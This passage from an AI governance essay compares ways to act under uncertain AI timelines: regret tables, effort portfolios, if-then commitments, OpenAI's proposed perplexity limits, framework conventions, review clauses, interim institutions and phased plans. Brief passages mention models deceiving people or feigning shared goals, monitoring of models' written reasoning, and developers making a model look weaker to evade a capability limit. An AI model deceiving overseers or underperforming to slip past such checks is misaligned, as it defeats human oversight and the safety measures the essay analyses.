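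Policy can also change the timeline. Christiano thinks AI development should probably slow down now, until security and governance are good enough for companies and governments to slow it later. In the example, a slowdown that turned short timelines into middling ones would raise the value of starting the full institution now from 18 to 42. The model also assumes that the harm is equally large whenever it comes, and that the light measure neither builds support for the full institution nor replaces it. It assumes too that the two don't compete for money and attention, which may be its least realistic assumption.

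### Choosing without trusted probabilities

An advisory body may not trust any set of probabilities enough to use them in this way. Narayanan and Kapoor reject cost-benefit analysis based on the probability of AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules, but AI catastrophe has no record of similar events and no precise model. The resulting estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. Christiano also says that no such record or model exists, but he is still willing to give rough numbers.

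In 2003, Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out a method for cases like this, called *robust decision making*. Analysts list the options and simulate each one in many possible futures. They look for an option that does acceptably in most of them, and then for the conditions in which it fails. If they can change the option to prevent the failure, they do so and test it again. Decision-makers discuss probabilities only at the end, if at all, when they ask whether the remaining failures are likely enough to matter.

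A common measure in this method is regret, the difference between what an option achieves in a given future and what the best available option would have achieved in that future. The table gives the regret for each option in the invented example.

| Option | Harm in year 3 | Harm in year 10 | Harm in year 25 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light measure only | 0 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Full institution started now | 20 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
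| Full institution started in year 5 | 20 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Light measure, then full institution started now | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Light measure, then full institution started in year 5 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Adopting the light measure and starting a full institution now has the smallest worst-case regret, whatever the probabilities of the dates. This assumes that the early design works in every future. If the analysts add futures in which it is useless, the same plan averts only 20 units of harm when the harm comes in year 25, compared with 70 for governments that waited. Its largest regret rises to 50, and the safest choice becomes the light measure followed by a full institution started in year 5, which has a largest regret of 40.

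The analysts would then try to repair the plan by adding a review in year 5, when the founders could abandon a failed design and start again. This brings the largest regret back down to 10, which is a reason to build review clauses and triggers into an early institution. The result also depends heavily on which futures the analysts include. Xavier (2026) reports in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* that the OECD's scenarios for AI up to 2030 range from a plateau to faster progress and have no probabilities attached. A test that left out the plateau would make strong early institutions look better than they are.

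Defence planners already work in a similar way. RAND notes that they prepare for a conflict over Taiwan because it is plausible and would be very serious, without first agreeing on how likely it is. Plans for difficult scenarios also tend to help in easier ones.

Some policies help in one future and do harm in another, so robustness doesn't settle every choice. Narayanan and Kapoor list many measures that should help whatever happens, including early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents, more technical expertise in government and more international cooperation on AI. They also expect a conflict over who should control the technology. If AI may escape human control, it helps to have few developers and strong central oversight. If AI is a normal technology, the main danger is misuse by people and companies, which concentrated control makes worse. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer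 several regulators to a single one, and doubt that a compromise between the two views would work.

Their argument counts against an international agency that restricts who may train advanced models, because such an agency would do harm if they are right about AI. It counts much less against an agency that collects evidence, trains evaluators and helps states respond to incidents, because those tasks resemble the measures on their list. An advisory body that can't decide between the two views could recommend the second agency now and draft the powers the first would need, without yet asking governments to grant them.

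### A portfolio over timelines

A community could divide its effort among plans that each suit a different timeline, instead of looking for one plan that is acceptable in every future. Some of this work would turn out to be unnecessary, as happens with insurance. Two Oxford researchers developed much of the reasoning behind this approach for people trying to reduce the risk of human extinction.

Toby Ord pointed out in a 2014 essay on the timing of such work that some kinds of effort are worth more early and others late. People see nearby problems more clearly than distant ones, so detailed work on a particular risk is usually better done close to when the risk arises. Choosing a direction, building skills and recruiting others are worth more at the start, because later work builds on them. So are tasks that people must do in sequence. This is another reason for an AI agency's founders to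 settle membership rules and train staff before writing detailed technical standards.

Owen Cotton-Barratt argued in 2015 that early scenarios deserve more attention than their probability alone would suggest. Only people working now can prepare for danger that comes soon, while many others will have time to work on danger that is far off. The argument also relies on diminishing returns, with each extra person adding less than the one before.

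An invented calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose danger comes early with a probability of 20% and late with a probability of 80%. People have 10 units of effort to spend now, and another 30 will become available later, in time only for the late scenario. Assume also that each doubling of effort on a scenario brings the same gain. If x units go to the early scenario, the aim is to make

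0.2 ln(x) + 0.8 ln(40 − x)

as large as possible. The best value of x is 8. Eight of the ten units available today should go to the scenario with only a one-in-five chance.

This argument favours preparing for early scenarios, but not necessarily building small institutions. Effort spent on an early scenario is wasted if nothing can be ready in time. How quickly returns to effort diminish also matters, and for institutions they may increase at first. An inspectorate with half the staff it needs to visit its sites may achieve much less than half of what a fully staffed one would. Hedging can then leave every plan with too little effort to work.

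Suppose, in the earlier example, that introducing the light measure diverts enough money and attention to delay the full institution from year 8 to year 16. The combination now averts 60 only if the harm comes in year 25, and 20 otherwise. On middling timelines its average falls from 48 to 32, below the 42 from concentrating on the full institution. A one-year delay would have made no difference, because the institution would still have been ready by year 10. On short timelines the delayed combination still averages 24, slightly more than either the light measure or the full institution alone.

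Whether to hedge therefore depends on how much the plans compete for the same resources. Incident reporting needs engineers and contacts in companies, while a draft charter needs lawyers and diplomats, so governments could support both without much loss to either. An inspectorate and a national evaluation institute would compete for the same few specialists, unless the institute trained people the inspectorate could later borrow. Political attention is harder to share. A body that issues one report to busy ministers may have to choose which proposal to put first, even if its staff have time to develop several.

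The portfolio is also shared among everyone working on the problem, so no single body has to cover all of it. If others already cover the near term well, an advisory body can add more by concentrating on the longer term. National institutes and the UN panel already work on the near term, but neither the panel nor the Global Dialogue has the job of designing an agency.

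## Arrangements that start small and grow on agreed conditions

An advisory body that recommends a modest agency now and drafts stronger powers for later also has to specify when those powers should take effect. Otherwise, governments will have to argue about the timing during a crisis, or may never decide it. Several arrangements are designed to settle this in advance.

| Arrangement | What founders fix now | What they leave open | Who decides later | Common failure |
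|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A condition and the action that follows it | When, or whether, the condition occurs | Whoever measures it | People dispute that it has occurred |
| Framework convention | General duties, regular meetings, a secretariat | Specific rules | Member states, through protocols | Protocols come late or bind few states |
| Review or expiry clause | A date | What happens on that date | The members or the legislature | Renewal becomes routine |
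| Interim institution | Staff and money for a few years | Legal form and permanent home | Funders and a possible successor | Nobody takes it over |
| Phased plan | The order of the steps | The content of later steps | Whoever is in charge by then | The mandate runs out between phases |

### If-then commitments

The best-known triggers for AI are if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop them in 2023, explains the idea in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). A company or government promises to have certain protections in place if an AI model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if the protections aren't ready.

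Karnofsky's main example is a model that could coach an amateur through making a weapon of mass destruction. The amateur has a college education and perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no specialist knowledge. The condition, or "tripwire", is met if the model's advice would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. The developer could then release the model only in a form that reliably withheld such advice from a determined user. It would also have to make it highly unlikely that terrorists would steal the model's weights. A developer that couldn't do both shouldn't even store the model.

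People who disagree about AI timelines can accept the same commitment to add protections once AI reaches a specified capability. Those who expect that capability next year expect the protections soon, while those who think it will never arrive expect to pay for little more than testing. This makes conditional commitments attractive to an advisory body whose members are as divided as Christiano and Narayanan.

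The difficulty is knowing when a model has reached the tripwire. The ideal experiment would give amateurs a model and basic equipment, and see whether they built the weapon more often than a control group. Nobody could responsibly run it, so researchers use substitutes:

- Participants attempt similar laboratory work with a harmless pathogen.
- A human expert plays the part of a future AI, which shows where amateurs most need help.
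- The model answers questions about chemistry or biology.

The question tests are the cheapest and most common, but they are much easier than making a weapon. A model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, but passing them doesn't show that a model is close. Karnofsky therefore suggests a buffer, so that the protections start when tests show the capability is near. A wide buffer will cause false alarms, and a company waiting to release a product will be tempted to dismiss a real alarm as false.

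People may also get used to what once alarmed them. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on LessWrong, imagines commitments someone might have written in 2020, such as a promise to pause if AI deceived people or pretended to share their goals. It argues that models have since done these things, or nearly done them, and that companies should now pause as if they had made the promise. But no company did make it, and people in 2020 might have chosen poor conditions, since deception in a laboratory test may be less dangerous than they pictured. Karnofsky himself warned in 2024 that many of the tests and protections of the time could look ill-conceived after another year or two. Still, if nobody writes a condition down, it is easy to make it a little harder to meet each time a model comes close.

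These arrangements are also vulnerable to competition. Karnofsky suggests that voluntary commitments include an escape clause that lets a company stop complying if a rival outside the system is close to building a more capable model. Such a clause is reasonable for one company, but if every company has one, a single outsider could release them all. States would face a similar problem. *There Is a Solution to AI’s Existential Risk Problem* raises the objections to a treaty based on if-then commitments that countries racing to the brink may be unable to stop there and that nobody has explained how they would check on one another.

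Karnofsky recommends triggers for only some risks. Triggers suit harms that people can prevent by acting before a particular event. Damage that builds up through many small incidents, such as chatbots' effects on mental health, has no obvious moment at which to act, so regular reviews probably suit it better.

### Perplexity as a trigger

Measurement is also the main difficulty with OpenAI's proposed industry-wide trigger. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits that no developer would cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric, Backed by Altman* (2026). Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, developed the idea eight days later in OpenAI's *People must remain in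 control of the future*. They want to limit how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve, but a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards to pass each threshold.

Their preferred yardstick is perplexity, used alongside other tests. A language model reads a text piece by piece and estimates what will come next. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. If the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of pᵢ, then over N tokens

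perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were guessing among eight equally likely options. Better models have lower perplexity, so the limit would be a minimum value that developers agreed on.

Supporters think a shared number could make companies' safety promises easier to compare and enforce, according to International Business Times. But a model's ability to predict text may not reflect every kind of risky behaviour, and a company near the limit would have reason to make its model look weaker than it is.

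Perplexity can mislead when models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, so that the logarithms of their probabilities add up to −500 for each. One model divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200. Their averages are −2 and −2.5 per token, which give perplexities of about 7.4 and 12.2. The second model looks much weaker only because its tokens are longer. A shared standard could correct this by counting characters instead of tokens, and it could also keep the test passages secret.

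Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for doing tasks well, is harder to correct for. It can make a model much better at programming without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company at the limit could therefore keep making its models more capable without lowering their perplexity.

OpenAI's plan to use other tests too could catch some of these gains, but it brings back human judgement. If a model stayed within the perplexity limit but did alarmingly well on another test, somebody would have to decide which result counted. OpenAI accepts that applying the standards will take some judgement, but doesn't say whose. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot.

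The proposal also needs a way to tell when developers may exceed a limit. OpenAI thinks the first threshold should depend on *monitorability*, roughly how well people can follow what a model is doing. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to the tools that monitor a model's written reasoning. International Business Times, citing Reuters, notes that he didn't define the milestone or say who would verify it. Without a clear definition, a limit could last indefinitely or disappear whenever a company found it inconvenient.

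Companies have slowed down without a shared trigger. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. OpenAI says its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and that it doesn't know whether rivals follow comparable standards. A shared trigger could reduce that disadvantage if rivals trusted the measurement used to set it off.

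The EU's AI Act already contains a trigger with most of the parts that were missing from the thresholds the UN advisory body suggested in 2024. Those thresholds had neither a measure nor anyone with a duty to act. Under the Act, if a developer uses more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a general-purpose model, the law presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and take on extra duties. Computing power is easier to check than capability, but as algorithms improve, the trigger will work only if the Commission uses its authority to update the number in time.

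### Framework conventions

Under a framework convention, states first agree on general duties and a way to continue talking, then add specific rules in separate treaties called protocols. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, describe three kinds of clause that these conventions normally contain: those that set goals, those that create broad commitments that bind states even while they remain vague, and those that establish a regular conference of the parties and a secretariat. States usually have to join the convention before they can join its protocols.

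A framework convention with protocols added later has advantages for a technology that changes quickly. A detailed treaty is hard to amend, so mistakes made in 2027 could last for decades, while later protocols can draw on newer evidence. A framework might also keep rival groups of countries in one agreement. Villalobos and Maas worry that the United States and its allies could write one treaty on the safety of AI models while China leads developing countries into another on sharing AI's benefits. Both groups could more easily sign a single convention that included commitments on both safety and benefit-sharing.

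However, the protocols often take years to enter into force. The Convention on Biological Diversity entered into force in 1993, but its protocol on genetically modified organisms did not do so until 2003, and its protocol on sharing the benefits of genetic resources until 2014. The climate convention's protocols took about as long, but the first ozone protocol entered into force only four months after its convention.

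One explanation, from the lawyer Nele Matz-Lück, whom Villalobos and Maas cite, is that states tend to choose a framework because they are deadlocked over specific rules, and they are still deadlocked when they start work on the protocols. Some governments also treat the convention's minimum duties as all they need to do. Subject matter may affect the result too. Velasco and colleagues attribute part of the ozone protocol's success to its clearly defined scope, an advantage that an AI convention covering safety, human rights and economic benefits would lack.

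Villalobos and Maas propose a hybrid to reduce these problems. States would write detailed rules at once where they already agree, as they did for the transport of hazardous waste in the Basel Convention, which left liability to a later protocol. The AI convention would also:

- list protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps by set dates;
- let the conference of the parties develop basic verification without a new protocol;
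- link access to markets or AI benefits to compliance.

Letting the conference develop verification is probably the most useful of these, because it could avoid another round of ratifications. A deadline for negotiations is weaker, since governments can negotiate for years without agreeing. The nuclear powers, for example, have had a treaty duty to pursue disarmament talks since 1970. The hybrid also depends on how much states agree on. Villalobos and Maas suggest banning highly advanced systems that can plan over long periods, but companies now sell agents for their ability to do long tasks, so that ban would be hard to agree on.

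*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (2024), by Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues, proposes adopting protocols on the most urgent issues together with a framework convention. This would avoid a long gap between the two, but governments would have to settle the hardest questions at the start, which a framework convention normally lets them postpone.

The Council of Europe's AI convention relies on abstract principles because negotiators were short of time, according to Jasper Finke, one of the experts who helped shape it (Digital Watch, *The Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*). Global Partners Digital (2024) points out that the accompanying method for assessing AI systems would not bind states, so each could assess risks differently. According to GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), the compromises had some benefit because they made the convention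 easier for more countries to join and easier to adapt to new technology. GPPi expects the convention's value to depend on ratifications beyond Europe, on what states do at home and on whether the follow-up works.

### Review and expiry dates

Review and expiry clauses don't require anyone to predict what AI will do. Founders choose a date and leave the decision to people who will know more by then, which is why Koremenos treats a limited term as insurance. Founders also have to decide what happens if those people can't agree, because an arrangement with only a review clause continues and one with an expiry clause ends. An expiry clause suits emergency powers that governments might be reluctant to give up. A review clause is better for a register of AI incidents, because under an expiry clause a deadlock among members would interrupt years of records.

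Repeated reviews can turn a temporary arrangement into a permanent one, as happened with the Internet Governance Forum. The forum is an annual UN meeting where governments, companies and civil society groups discuss internet policy without making binding decisions. It first met in 2006 with a five-year mandate. The UN General Assembly renewed the mandate for five years in 2010 and for ten in 2015, then made the forum permanent in December 2025.

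The reviews kept the forum going, but none gave it the power to make rules. Renewal was easy partly because the forum required so little of governments. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is also a place for discussion, so governments might well renew it too without making it stronger. Now that the forum is permanent, its critics can no longer use an approaching expiry date to demand changes, much as states without nuclear weapons lost a bargaining tool when the Non-Proliferation Treaty became permanent.

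The AI Act has a more elaborate review schedule. Each year the European Commission must consider whether to change the lists of high-risk and banned uses. It must evaluate several other parts of the Act by 2 August 2028, report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029, and do both again every four years. The Commission can add high-risk uses itself unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, but changing the list of bans requires new legislation.

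Pressure to change the Act came well before those dates. Most of its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the rules apply once standards and other support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

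A law's rules can take effect when the standards for them are finished, or on a fixed date if the standards are late. Without the fixed date, companies that disliked the rules would gain from every delay in writing the standards. But a review clause can't stop a legislature from reopening a law before the scheduled review, and people who want to weaken the law can use the reopening as easily as people who want to improve it.

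### Interim institutions

Another way to start small is to build a prototype institution without waiting for a treaty. In *Philanthropy’s Urgent Opportunity to Create the Interim International AI Institution*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, Harris and Deb (2024) ask private donors to fund one for three years. It would bring 50 to 60 experts to one place to help governments write compatible AI laws, develop common standards and test a global system for licensing AI. The staff would record what worked and recommend a successor. The United Nations could take over the institution within the three years or when they end.

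Donors can act faster than governments, and Harris and Deb point to Ted Turner's gift of $1 billion to UN causes in 1997, when the United States was withholding its dues. The foundation Turner created still channels money to UN programmes. But the UN already had members and a mandate, and a new institute would have neither.

Harris and Deb put the cost in the tens of millions of dollars. If it were $30 million, 55 experts would cost about $180,000 each per year, including travel and premises. That seems plausible for a small expert staff, but it leaves little for building computing capacity for researchers around the world, which they also suggest.

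The handover is the weakest part of the plan. The United Nations would have no duty to accept the institute, and governments might distrust rules that private donors had paid to develop. Harris and Deb recognise that donors' power needs checks and that the institute would eventually need a democratic mandate. Founders could reduce the risk by agreeing on a successor before they hire anyone. If they can't, they could choose work that would still be useful if the institute closed, such as tested audit methods that anyone could adopt.

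The existing AI summits could grow in a similar way. Velasco and colleagues recommend a small core team that stays from one summit to the next and works alongside staff from the host country. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together, and the team would gain staff and formal duties only as the work expanded. The team would have government backing from the start, unlike the donors' institute, but it would depend on each host's cooperation.

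### Phased plans

In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, New York University researchers Camelli and de Mooij (2026) propose a 24-month route to a global agreement. Six months would go to finding common priorities, a year to developing proposals and six months to writing a text for the UN General Assembly. The text would have six annexes, including one on testing advanced models and another on access to computing power.

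The sixth annex, an options paper from the Secretary-General, would compare a council, a coordinating mechanism among UN agencies, and an observatory as options for the long-term institution. Leaving the institution to this annex lets work on shared testing begin before governments agree on one, but it also makes the institution easy to postpone again.

The timetable doesn't fit the Dialogue's mandate. Camelli and de Mooij describe the Dialogue as a non-negotiating forum with no new money from the UN's regular budget. If the 24 months began when they published their plan in January 2026, the drafting phase would run from July 2027 to January 2028, but the second and last Dialogue in the current mandate is in May 2027. The General Assembly would have to extend the process and let somebody negotiate the text.

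Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, apply phases to a much more drastic measure. They believe that AI development on its present course will probably lead to catastrophe, and want governments to be able to halt it worldwide. The halt might begin with a pause of months or years and continue as a moratorium lasting decades. They ask which decisions governments must make before or during the short pause and which they can leave until later. Their agenda suggests roughly this division:

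- Before a pause, governments would settle who can order one, how to respond to an emergency, where the advanced chips are, and how to detect and stop dangerous training.
- During the pause, they would agree on what to prohibit internationally, how to verify compliance, how to respond to violations, and what a longer halt would require.
- During a longer moratorium, they would decide which AI uses are safe enough to allow, how to continue research cautiously, and when to lift the restrictions.

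The reasoning can be useful even to someone who opposes a long moratorium. Governments can put off a decision as long as waiting doesn't remove the choice. They can decide later which medical uses of AI to allow, for example. But if untracked chips and the knowledge of how to use them spread widely, governments may no longer be able to enforce a pause.

Much of the agenda consists of questions, about 400 in all, and some of the most important remain unanswered. Barnett and Scher would lift the halt when people had "justified confidence" that development wouldn't cause catastrophe, but nobody has a test for that. They also suggest that the United States could stop first and use its lead over China to negotiate, but that pause might be too short to reach an agreement. Guest expected one to be signed about four years after governments recognised the danger, so a lead of several months would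 be far too short unless the two countries had done most of the work on it in advance.

### A worked design

A trigger and a review date can work together. Suppose a group of states opens a small AI office on 1 January 2028. Its staff collect incident reports, test leading models and keep an inspection plan ready. The states have already agreed on inspectors' rights of entry and set aside money to hire them.

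The trigger is the length of the longest software task that the best AI system can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When the office opens, that length is 40 hours. The founders believe that systems able to do 2,000-hour tasks, about a year's work, would be dangerous without inspections. They need 18 months to recruit and train inspectors.

The office's director decides whether a test result is valid. Once the director confirms that a system has reached the trigger, hiring starts automatically unless two-thirds of the member states vote within 30 days to stop it. A deadlock among the states therefore can't prevent the hiring. The director serves a single term, so no government can offer reappointment in return for the ruling it wants. The states review the whole arrangement on 1 January 2030.

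The table compares two possible triggers. Task length doubles every four months in the fast case and every 18 months in the slow case.

| Trigger | Progress | Trigger reached | Inspectors ready | Danger level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | Fast | May 2028 | Start of November 2029 | Mid-November 2029 |
| 80 hours | Slow | July 2029 | January 2031 | June 2036 |
| 1,000 hours | Fast | July 2029 | January 2031 | November 2029 |
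| 1,000 hours | Slow | December 2034 | June 2036 | June 2036 |

The 1,000-hour trigger works only if progress is slow. If progress is fast, the inspectors are 14 months late. The 80-hour trigger works in both cases, but in the slow case the inspectors are ready more than five years before anyone needs them. In general, the highest trigger that leaves enough time is

danger level ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time)

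which gives about 88 hours for fast progress and 1,000 hours for slow progress.

The review date helps limit the cost of an early trigger. If progress is fast, the inspectors are already at work by January 2030. If it is slow, the best systems can do tasks of about 100 hours by then, and the states are only a third of the way through building the inspectorate. They could stop at a small core of trained inspectors and set a new trigger for hiring the rest. If the core cut the remaining lead time to six months, a trigger of about 700 hours would be early enough even if progress then became fast.

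The fast case leaves a margin of only about two and a half weeks, so inspectors would be late if a company used a new model privately for two months before letting the office test it. The design also depends on the United States and China joining, since most of the sites inspectors would need to visit are in those countries. A trigger determines when states use their inspection powers, but they still have to agree on those powers beforehand.

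The result also depends heavily on lead time. If the inspectorate took five years to build, the trigger for fast progress would have to be set at a task length of less than four minutes, a level AI systems passed years ago. Founders who expected fast progress would then need to start building at once rather than wait for a trigger.
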